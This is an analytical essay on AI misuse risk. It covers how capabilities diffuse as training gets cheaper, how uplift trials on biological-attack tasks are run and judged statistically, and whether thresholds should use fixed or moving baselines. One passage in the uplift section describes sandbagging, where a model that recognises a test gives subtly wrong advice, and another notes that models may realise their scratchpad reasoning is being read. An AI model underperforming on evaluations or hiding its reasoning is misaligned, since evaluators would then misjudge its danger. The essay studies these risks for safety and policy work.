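Capabilities would spread even if nobody published a model's parameters, because training keeps getting cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two causes. Better hardware provides more computing operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from the same number of operations, so the same money buys more performance every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

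These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that developers get better performance for the same budget, so those that could already afford the old level move on to a higher one.

Suppose it costs $100 million today to train a model with some dangerous capability, and the cost falls by 90% every two years. This rate is cautious, since Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A company with $10 million could train such a model in two years, and a group with $1 million could do so in four. By then, a developer with $100 million could train a model that would cost $10 billion today.

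Pilz and colleagues conclude that new dangers should appear first among the developers that spend the most, so regulators can find most of these dangers by watching a few companies. But a developer that tests only its newest models will not account for the growing number of people who have access to older capabilities.

The basic version of the argument assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new techniques, and that people use only the models they train themselves. In practice, leading companies have increased their spending much faster than others and keep many of their algorithms secret, which lengthens their lead. But people can also use models they didn't train, which shortens that lead. They can rent a capability through an API, download it or steal it instead of spending $100 million to develop it.

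The leaders' advantage can also shrink if the task has a ceiling, because smaller developers catch up once further improvement makes no practical difference. If a model already gives near-perfect instructions for an attack, a better one adds little for the attacker, and the main thing that can still change is how many people have access to such a model.

### Few attackers, scarce materials and better defences

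All this assumes that more access means more risk. One reason for doubt is that hardly anyone wants to carry out a mass attack. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner describes the contrary view, common among people who work on AI safety, that there are enough bad actors, such as terrorist groups, to make wide access to these capabilities dangerous.

Whether new users are as dangerous as the old ones depends on what kept them out before. If the price kept them out, the best-funded attackers may already have had access. Suppose ten of the first 1,000 users try an attack, as before, but only nine of the next 9,000 do, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. A tenfold increase in users then raises the number of attempts from 10 to 19, and the expected number of successes from 0.2 to 0.38.

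Attempts can rise faster than the number of users if vetting had kept out people who were more likely to attempt an attack. Suppose one vetted user in 10,000 would try an attack each year, so 1,000 vetted users make an average of 0.1 attempts a year. When the developer drops the vetting, 9,000 members of the public join, of whom 1% try. The number of users rises tenfold, but attempts rise about 900-fold. A very small share of users can still matter when access is nearly universal. If one in a million of ten million users tries an attack each year, there are ten attempts a year, the same number as in the original example.

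Attackers also need materials and practical skill. Pilz and colleagues suggest that controls on laboratory equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders could stop people from making dangerous pathogens even if the necessary knowledge were widely available. If only one in 20 attackers obtains the materials, and the 2% chance of success applies only to those who do, the overall chance falls to 0.1%. The expected number of successes among 10,000 users then falls from two a year to 0.1.

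Scarcity of this kind lowers the risk at every level of access, but giving access to ten times as many people still multiplies the risk by ten. Scarcity stops that growth only if the supply is fixed. If exactly five illicit orders a year get past the screeners, whoever places them, the expected number of successes is 0.1 whether ten people try or 100. This protection is much weaker against cyberattacks, which require little beyond a computer. Practical skill may also become less scarce if models get better at coaching people through laboratory work.

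Defenders gain access too, and the performance effect means the best-funded ones can use better models than most attackers. A software company might use a leading model to find and fix a flaw before anyone can exploit it with a weaker one. To cancel out a tenfold rise in attempts, defenders would have to cut each attempt's chance of success tenfold, from 2% to 0.2% in the example. They could conceivably do this for a widely used program, because one patch can protect millions of computers.

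After a flaw is found, though, developers still have to write a patch, and system administrators have to install it without disrupting the people who depend on the system. According to Lawfare, frontier AI currently speeds up the discovery of flaws much more than the development of patches. Defenders may also need legal permission to let AI act on sensitive networks, and Pilz and colleagues warn that protecting people from AI-driven manipulation could require monitoring their private messages.

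In biology, a better model may not help the defender much. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. They think biotechnology may greatly favour attackers. The balance is less clear in cybersecurity, where the same tools serve both sides. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that this uncertainty has made the debate over free release more about ideology than evidence.

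These replies weaken the simple model but don't refute it. A developer can't assume that ten times as many people with access means ten times the harm. But before assuming that the risk stays the same, it would need specific evidence about who the new users are, what else they lack, or what defenders have done. That evidence is easier to get for software, where defenders can count the systems they have patched, than for biological weapons.

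### Adaptation buffers

Defenders benefit most if they get a capability before attackers do. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this head start an adaptation buffer, meaning the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). She argues that society should use this time to build resilience, which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep the capability out of the wrong hands altogether.

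The idea has precursors. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 of a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that limits on what models can do become less feasible and less effective over time, and urged more attention to adaptation as a complement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* goes further, calling non-proliferation brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint", whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

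If a developer releases a closed model on the day it demonstrates a new capability, the lags above suggest a buffer of about three to eight months before people can download an equivalent. The buffer is shorter if the developer fails to notice the capability, because defenders then lose some or all of their warning. It disappears if the developer publishes the parameters straight away or someone steals them.

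A developer can lengthen the buffer by giving defenders access first. Keeping the model from the public may also slow rivals, some of which might otherwise train on its outputs (distillation). But the developer can't extend the buffer indefinitely. Even if all the leading companies paused, the access effect would gradually let others develop the same capabilities, so Pilz and colleagues think an extended pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of computing power.

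Whether a few months is enough depends on the defence. A software company can often patch a flaw in that time. Drafting and passing a law on DNA screening, then getting every supplier to comply, would probably take years, so governments would have to start before anyone has demonstrated the capability.

Adaptation buffers can also hold back the benefits of frontier models by keeping them off the market, as Lawfare points out. This delay is easiest to justify when defenders are using the time. If a company withholds a model for a year and an equivalent open-weight model appears after four months, the remaining eight months deprive its customers of the model but do little to keep the capability from attackers.

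## How a substantial increase in risk is measured

Raman and colleagues state their limits for weapons as amounts of uplift, so a developer applying them usually has to run an uplift study. A single study gives only an estimate, which may be far from the true uplift. The developer also needs a rule for cases where the estimate is below the limit but the true uplift could be above it.

### How an uplift study works

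Researchers first decide whose abilities to test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI models help novices with hands-on laboratory work. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques.

Researchers next divide the participants at random, so that any difference in skill or motivation between the groups is due to chance. In this trial, an independent statistician assigned 76 people to a control group, which could use search engines, videos and online textbooks. The researchers blocked AI tools on this group's devices. The other 77 people could use the same resources and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

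Both groups then attempt the same task, which is usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. Hong and colleagues set five laboratory exercises that resembled parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence but involved no dangerous pathogen. Participants worked alone for eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

Assessors score the results without knowing who had the model. Hong and colleagues mixed the samples from both groups before testing them, so staff couldn't guess where a sample came from. When participants write plans, scoring depends more on judgement. For Meta's Llama 3, experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning graded attack plans on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. But participants know whether they have a chatbot, and people who expect it to help may try harder.

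Finally, the researchers compare the groups. The main measure in Hong and colleagues' trial was how many people completed all three core exercises. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is minus 1.4 percentage points, and the ratio of the success rates is 0.79. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

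A poorly designed test can make a model look less helpful than it is if people in the control group also use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that they may use commercial AI tools after hours or come across AI-written answers in a search engine. Bonuses for good results encourage participants to try harder but also give them a reason to cheat. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four members of the control group admitted occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

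### Detectable, significant and substantial effects

An effect is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large (conventionally, less than 5% of the time). A detectable effect isn't necessarily significant. Whether an effect is substantial depends on how much it adds to the danger. Because significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect, an effect can be significant without being substantial, or the reverse.

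Suppose that 20% of 10,000 people succeed at a task without a model, and 22% of another 10,000 succeed with it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 studies, so the effect is statistically significant, but a rise of two points is small. Now suppose that two people out of ten succeed without the model, and five out of another ten succeed with it. The rise of 30 points exceeds the Berkeley rule's 25 points, but it isn't statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about 17% of the time.

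A study's statistical power is the probability that it will find a significant effect if there is a real effect of a given size. If a model raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, a study with ten people in each group would detect the rise only about a quarter of the time. A small study that finds no significant effect is therefore weak evidence of safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report which effects their studies had enough power to find.

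Even a large trial can turn out to have little statistical power. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The exercises proved much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes per failure), which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12%.

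A study with few participants can detect a large effect when each person attempts several tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, with and without AI agents. The agents gave a statistically significant benefit, but the sample was too small to show whether they helped in every field or only in some. A developer would need to know this before applying such a result to a different task.

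### Early studies

The best-known early uplift studies, published in 2024, asked participants to write plans for biological attacks. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving some of them GPT-4 and the rest only the internet. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 100, the experts' gain would be 8.8 points, slightly less than the 10 that Raman and colleagues give as an example of a merely detectable effect.

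Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, a research organisation, also found no significant difference between teams with and without a model. Compared with teams without a model, teams using one model scored slightly lower on average, and teams using another scored slightly higher. The participants used public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the study measured the models together with their safeguards. OpenAI had given its participants a version that refused less often.

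Anthropic ran a more intensive trial for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric. Graded scores carry more information than a pass or fail, so this trial has more statistical power than the ten-person example above. Chance can still shift the average of such a small group considerably.

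*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable and as one reason the company gave Opus 4 stricter protections. Few companies had comparable evidence. The Future of Life Institute listed no uplift trials for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The list presumably covers only more recent models, since OpenAI and Meta had both run such trials on earlier ones.

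These studies all tested planning. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was one of the first to test practical work. It was a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. The group with an AI model did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant. The paper presents such studies mainly as a way to learn how people and AI systems work together, and acknowledges that a larger study would be more likely to capture the important interactions.

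### The mean rule and the upper-bound rule

Raman and colleagues describe two ways to compare a study's result with a limit. Under the mean rule, a model passes if the average estimate of its uplift is below the limit. Under the upper-bound rule, it passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the limit. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value.

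Suppose a developer must act if a model at least doubles people's chance of success. The table applies the two rules to three estimates from Hong and colleagues' trial, using this invented limit to show how far apart the rules can be.

| What the estimate covers | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval | Mean rule, limit 2 | Upper-bound rule, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core exercises, direct count | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Pass | Fail |
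| All three core exercises, statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | Pass | Fail |
| A typical exercise, statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | Pass | Fail |

The first row shows the comparison that Hong and colleagues registered in advance. The other two rows come from an analysis they chose after seeing how few people had finished. This analysis pools the results of all five exercises, which makes it more sensitive, and gives an 86% probability that AI models help at least somewhat with a typical exercise. Its intervals are Bayesian, so each contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The pooled figures deserve a little less trust, because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing results can unintentionally choose one that favours a particular answer.

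Hong and colleagues conclude that the uplift on each exercise is probably modest and that the data exclude an effect larger than about 2.6 times. Both claims are reasonable, but neither would be enough for a developer that had to rule out a doubling.

The mean rule is lenient when a model is close to the limit. If the true uplift is exactly at the limit, the estimate will fall below it about half the time, and the model will pass. Under the upper-bound rule, such a model passes only about 2.5% of the time. The upper-bound rule also gives developers more reason to recruit additional participants, because a small study gives a wide interval. Passing a model whenever its effect wasn't statistically significant would be a weaker test than either of the Berkeley rules, because a developer could pass almost any model by testing very few people.

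The main drawback of the upper-bound rule is that harmless models will often fail it. Suppose 6.6% of novices completed the core exercises with or without a model. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 230 people per group to give the model an even chance of passing with a limit of 2, and about 620 to give it a 90% chance. With an easier task that 30% of novices could complete unaided, about 100 people per group would be enough for a 90% chance. That study would be cheaper, but the developer would learn less about the hard steps that stop most attackers.

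How a developer expresses the limit can matter as much as which rule it picks. Hong and colleagues' main result passes both rules under the Berkeley limit of 25 percentage points, because the upper end of the interval is only about six points. But that limit applies to each stage of an attack. In the cell-culture exercise, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The upper end of the interval for this 13.5-point rise is about 29 points, so this stage would fail the upper-bound rule.

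The difference is even clearer in Zhang and colleagues' study, in which novices answered biology questions and solved problems on a computer, sometimes for many hours. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. As a ratio of accuracy, the interval is roughly 2.4 to 5.3, so the models would fail both rules if the limit were a doubling. In percentage points, the rise is about 12 on average and about 22 at the upper end, so the models would pass both rules if the limit were 25 points. These are averages over very different tests, though. On one set of questions about human pathogens, accuracy rose from 10% to 41%.

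The choice of rule also affects how much of a developer's safety margin is left for later changes, such as falling prices. Under the mean rule, some of the margin has to cover the chance that the study underestimated the uplift. The upper-bound rule already allows for sampling error, so it leaves more of the margin. Neither rule corrects for an error that affects every participant, such as poor use of the model.

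### Why studies underestimate uplift

Inexperienced participants may get much less out of a model than a determined attacker would. Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of training in using AI models, but 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong with an experiment. Participants found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for another exercise.

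It isn't clear that more practice would have helped. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. But they chose how much to use the models, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit.

Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence of weak elicitation. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. The assisted novices also did worse than a model alone on several other tests, even though they could have copied its answers. A developer can check for this problem by also testing the model alone. If the model does much better than the assisted novices, the uplift study has probably missed some of the help that a more practised user could get.

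Study results also go out of date. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025, with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to participants only in August. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and other companies may build tools that make the models easier for novices to use. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

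Sandbagging can also make the result misleading. A model that recognises that it is being tested might give participants vague or subtly wrong advice, and the researchers would record a low uplift for a capable model. Recruiting more participants would make this worse, because it would narrow the confidence interval around an estimate that is too low. Raman and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed.

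Researchers can look for deception by checking whether a model's answers are consistent, or by letting it write out its reasoning in what appears to be a private space and then reading it. Raman and colleagues advise against relying on private notes with more capable models, which may work out that someone is reading them. Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity with its answers, but Raman and colleagues consider current methods for detecting deception too immature for high-stakes decisions. A long uplift study may be harder for a model to recognise as a test than a list of exam questions, because its participants ask the same kinds of questions as ordinary students, such as why their cells are dying. This advantage is plausible but untested.

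Some features of these studies can instead lead to overestimates of how much a model helps an attacker. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so nobody had to obtain materials or set up equipment. They also made some exercises simpler than the real work. An attacker stuck at a step the study left out gains less from a model than the results suggest.

### Benchmarks and expert ratings

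Benchmarks are much quicker to run than uplift studies, and for years they were useful because a model that knew less biology than an expert was unlikely to turn a novice into one. That reasoning no longer applied in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anthropic also reports that Claude went from below expert level to well above it within a year. Once a model outperforms experts, a higher score is little evidence of how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.

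Experts who relied on such scores might have expected a large uplift. Before Hong and colleagues published their results, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with access to AI models would complete the core exercises. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the large benefit they expected did not appear.

The trial still contains signs of smaller benefits that a count of finishers would miss. Hong and colleagues divided the exercises into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step. These steps can provide early warning, since someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve. But measuring more outcomes also raises the chance of a fluke. The improvement in cell culture became statistically significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who attended nearly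 all the sessions. They tested four exercises separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If a model had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

Expert reviewers can find fatal mistakes that an average score does not show. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that expert testers of Claude Opus 4 noted a "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, but also found critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In Anthropic's 2026 virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, participants with the model still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, and none wrote a complete protocol.

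Ratings are also imperfect, because experts may disagree about which errors are fatal and a written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. Small trials that rely on ratings are also noisy. In the same series, people using Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been worse at this task, but chance could also explain a difference of that size.

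Time is a bigger obstacle to large trials than cost. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. But companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running.

The METR author therefore proposes a large trial about every six months, with benchmarks for each model in between. If a trial found more uplift than the benchmarks had suggested, the company could tighten the safeguards on models it had already released. But some people might misuse a model before the trial ended, so the plan makes sense only if the risk over those months is tolerable. The plan doesn't work for open-weight models, because the company can't recall them.

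## What the increase is compared with

An uplift study reports the difference between two groups, so its result depends on what the control group can use as well as on the model. For example, novices using a model might score 60 out of 100 on an attack-planning test, with a limit of 25 points on the increase over the control group's score. The table gives invented scores for four possible control groups.

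| What the control group has | Control score | Rise with the model | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet as it was in 2021 | 30 | 30 | Yes |
| Today's internet, with AI tools blocked | 36 | 24 | No |
| The best open-weight model | 50 | 10 | No |
| The best model of any kind already available | 58 | 2 | No |

Only the internet of 2021 is a fixed baseline; the other three change over time. Today's internet improves as scientists publish new methods and websites fill up with AI-written answers, and in this example a six-point improvement is enough to reverse the verdict. The two AI baselines jump whenever a developer releases a better model. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) confirms that open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, so a capability that is new today may soon be part of the open-weight baseline.

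Some companies have written fixed baselines into their thresholds. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline for biology, and measures the effect of AI on its own research against what its researchers could do in 2024. Raman and colleagues note that Anthropic's October 2024 policy referred to information on the web around 2023. But a developer can't easily restrict participants to what was online in an earlier year. If it gives the control group today's internet, it will probably underestimate the increase since the baseline year, and its margin has to cover the difference.

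The right baseline also depends on the attacker. Raman and colleagues consider web searches a suitable comparison for the many people with little technical training. For skilled attackers, they suggest adding textbooks and technical documents that aren't on the open internet.

### The argument from marginal risk

The case for comparing a model with other models draws on Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They measure the marginal risk of deliberate misuse of open-weight models against closed models, older technology or another reference point. People who use the idea to defend a release usually reason as follows:

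1. A release is responsible only for harm that would not have happened without it.
2. People who would misuse the model can already get equally good help elsewhere.
3. They would use that other help if the developer withheld the model.
4. Withholding the model would therefore prevent little harm.

Kapoor and colleagues offer a procedure for checking claims that open models add risk. An analyst first identifies the attackers and their methods, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. After setting this baseline, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining assumptions.

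Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two dangers and got different results. They judged the marginal risk from attackers looking for software flaws to be low. Attackers already had free automated tools, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but people could now fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share the model with others who had no expertise. Some of these models run on a phone, and there had already been victims.

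The 2024 finding on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Astra is a closed model, so this doesn't show that open models now add much risk, but anyone citing the 2024 finding today would need to repeat the analysis.

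Kapoor and colleagues also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse left out part of the analysis. They say this doesn't make those studies wrong. It also doesn't show that the models are safe, because the marginal risk is unknown without the missing comparison.

The claim that attackers can already get equally good help is often the hardest to establish. An open language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. Whether the two are equivalent depends on how long a novice would need to find the same facts online and put them in order. Two models with equal test scores may also differ if one refuses dangerous requests. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake, which is to assume that a closed model is safe when users may be able to get around its safeguards.

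Even if equivalent help exists today, it may not last. A developer might publish a model's parameters on the grounds that a rival's closed model is just as capable. If the rival then shuts its model down or repairs its safeguards, that justification disappears, but the open model stays in circulation.

Two companies can also use each other's models as an excuse to keep selling their own. If the models are equally dangerous, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would achieve little, although withdrawing both would achieve a lot. So even if the argument is sound for one company acting alone, it can be unsound for a government that can restrict both.

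Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that low marginal risk settles whether to release a model. Their procedure includes no method for weighing the added risk against benefits such as more competition and easier research, and it covers only dangers already identified. The weighing is easy when the added risk is close to zero, but somebody still has to decide how often to accept a small increase.

### How small increases add up

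Raman and colleagues object that if developers compare each model only with existing ones, total risk can keep growing while every release passes. They consider other models a useful comparison, but not the only one. They are firmest about open-weight models, arguing that a developer should not justify one open release by comparing it with its previous open release. They call this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

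In a hypothetical example, novices score 30 points without AI, each new open-weight model adds 10 points, and the limit is a rise of 25 points.

| Release | Novices' score | Rise over the previous model | Rise over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Third | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Fourth | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Fifth | 80 | 10 | 50 |

The third release crosses the limit under the fixed baseline, but no release crosses it under the moving one, even though the total rise after five releases is 50 points, twice the limit. A developer that already had a model that produced the full 50-point rise could release it in five steps, a few months apart, and pass every time. A moving baseline therefore favors frequent small releases over rare large ones, even when the total increase is the same.

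Raman and colleagues fear "exponential growth in risk", but in this example the score rises in a straight line and cannot pass 100. "Exponential" fits better when the limit is relative. For example, a developer might have to act only when a model doubles an attacker's chance of success compared with the previous release. If each release multiplies that chance by 1.5, none crosses the limit, but after five releases the chance is 7.6 times as high.

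Some supporters of open release accept the objection. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that small increases can compound into a substantial one even when each release looks acceptable. They ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models, jointly produced the framework.

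But Tse and colleagues also base the amount of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. If the best closed models were at 80 in the example, a model at 60 might qualify for the simplified evaluation despite being 30 points above the level without AI. The framework partly addresses this by setting separate red lines for each danger, such as biological threats, and requiring developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses one.

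A defender of marginal risk can correctly reply that refusing the fifth release would remove only the last 10 points, because the first four models are already out. The objection doesn't refute the argument about any single release, but it shows that a series of defensible decisions under the same rule can produce a total that nobody would have approved at the start.

### Rules that follow the competition

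The biology threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a fixed baseline, but the required safeguards can depend on what competitors do. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective, which presumably means more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out.

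The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because it takes the competitor's release as given. Suppose novices score 60 with a rival's model that has no safeguards, and 35 with an equally capable OpenAI model that has them. OpenAI could loosen its safeguards until novices scored 55 and argue that attackers would use the rival's model anyway. If the rival later withdrew its model, novices could still score 55 until OpenAI tightened its safeguards again.

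The best defence of the clause is that strict safeguards also block legitimate users, such as biologists with innocent questions, while adding little protection when attackers have an alternative. The requirement to stay more protective also stops companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting one another. But the clause lets the least careful developer set the minimum for all of them, and any newcomer with weaker safeguards can lower it further.

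It is unclear whether the clause will survive the framework rewrite that Constantin reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards. This is OpenAI's own account, but it describes a company that was not simply matching its competitors.

OpenAI used both kinds of baseline when it released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It first fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate what an attacker might do after downloading it. The fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. It might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models. The release therefore passed against both the fixed baseline of o3 and the moving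 baseline of existing open models, though slight increases over the moving baseline can accumulate.

The European Union uses a moving baseline for a narrower purpose. In the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers commit to protecting their models against theft, except models that are less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

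Marginal-risk reasoning is most convincing here, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free, and no company can withdraw the better one. The exemption covers only security, so the developer must still assess the model's other risks. The word "inferior" is the weak point, because a model could be worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at virology, and a thief might want it for that reason. The exemption is safe only if the downloadable model is at least as good at every dangerous task.

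A separate rule in the Code does compare models on specific dangers. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on tests of both general ability and the specific danger. The Code allows developers to ignore small gains that don't materially increase the risk. Those gains could add up if each approved model became the reference for the next. The European Commission limits this by requiring newer reference models to have completed a full risk assessment. For models already on the market when the Code came out, the Commission instead asks that the developer know them well and have no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable.

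### Combining the two baselines

One possible compromise is to use a fixed baseline for the threshold and a moving one for the release decision. The threshold would then measure the total danger AI has added, and the release decision would depend partly on what withholding one more model could achieve.

In the five-release example, this compromise fails if the moving comparison can override the threshold. The third model crosses the limit, so its developer has to consider safeguards or a delay. The developer then observes that the model adds only 10 points to what people can already download, and publishes it. The fourth and fifth developers do the same, so despite the extra paperwork, the total still reaches 50, as it would have without the threshold.

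The compromise works better if the moving comparison applies to a model above the threshold only when that model adds nothing. The third model, at 60, would then fail, because the best downloadable model is at 50. Developers who followed the rule could not raise the total themselves. But if a single developer outside the rule published a model at 80, everyone else could then match it. That concession is hard to avoid, because withholding a model at 75 would do little good once one at 80 is freely available.

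Testing error could still let small increases accumulate. If a test can't distinguish scores three points apart, five successive models could each add three points undetected, for a total increase of 15 points. Developers can prevent this by comparing every model with the same original model rather than with the latest one to pass.

Comparing only capabilities also misses falling prices. Two open-weight models might both bring novices to a score of 60, but one needs a server that 1,000 people can afford, while the other runs on a home computer that 10,000 people own. The second model adds no points, but if its users are as dangerous as those of the first, it multiplies the expected number of successful attacks by ten. An existing model should therefore count as equivalent only if it is as cheap and easy to use as the new one and its safeguards are no harder to remove.

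How much a developer can rely on a moving baseline should also depend on how it releases the model. A developer that offers access through an API can withdraw the model if the comparison turns out to be wrong. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely and through an API, and finally, after completing its safety evaluations, as downloadable parameters. The last stage of such a release needs the strictest comparison because the developer can't reverse it.

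If the baseline is fixed, almost every new frontier model will exceed the threshold once widely available models do, and the threshold will no longer help a developer tell new models apart. This matters little if crossing the threshold means adding safeguards, but a lot if it means halting development.

Developers can change the limit at a scheduled review, provided that society's ability to withstand the harm has changed. Tse and colleagues argue that the same capability can be above or below a threshold depending on this ability. Evidence that DNA suppliers now screen their orders, or that companies patch software faster, could therefore justify a higher limit. A competitor's release could not, because it does not improve the public's protection.

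## How large a margin must be to last until the next review

A crack in an aircraft's wing keeps growing after an inspector has cleared the plane to fly, and someone has to find it before the part fails. Engineers therefore base the safety margin on how fast cracks grow and how long the plane flies between inspections. An AI developer can set its margin the same way, although it knows much less about how fast the danger grows.

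### Growing cracks and drifting instruments

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Damage Tolerance Inspection Methodology for Slow Crack Growth Metallic Structure* (2012), engineers assume that every critical part contains a small flaw from the start. They calculate how many flight hours the flaw would need to reach the size at which the part fails, and inspectors must do the first inspection at half that time.

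A part that passes inspection may still have a crack, because every inspection method misses flaws below a certain size. Engineers assume the part has a flaw just too small to detect, and they schedule the next inspection at half the time that flaw would take to become critical. If it would take 6,000 hours, inspectors return every 3,000. A crack they narrowly missed will be large enough to find at the next inspection, with 3,000 hours left to repair it. Later intervals are usually shorter than the first, because the smallest detectable flaw is usually larger than the flaw engineers assume at the start.

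Engineers halve the time because their calculation may be wrong. AFGROW's *Slow Crack Growth Structure*, part of a handbook on aircraft design, explains a similar factor of two as an allowance for variation in materials and manufacturing quality, and for unreliable inspections. The Air Force also tracks how crews use each aircraft, and inspects aircraft sooner if they fly under heavier loads than the designers expected.

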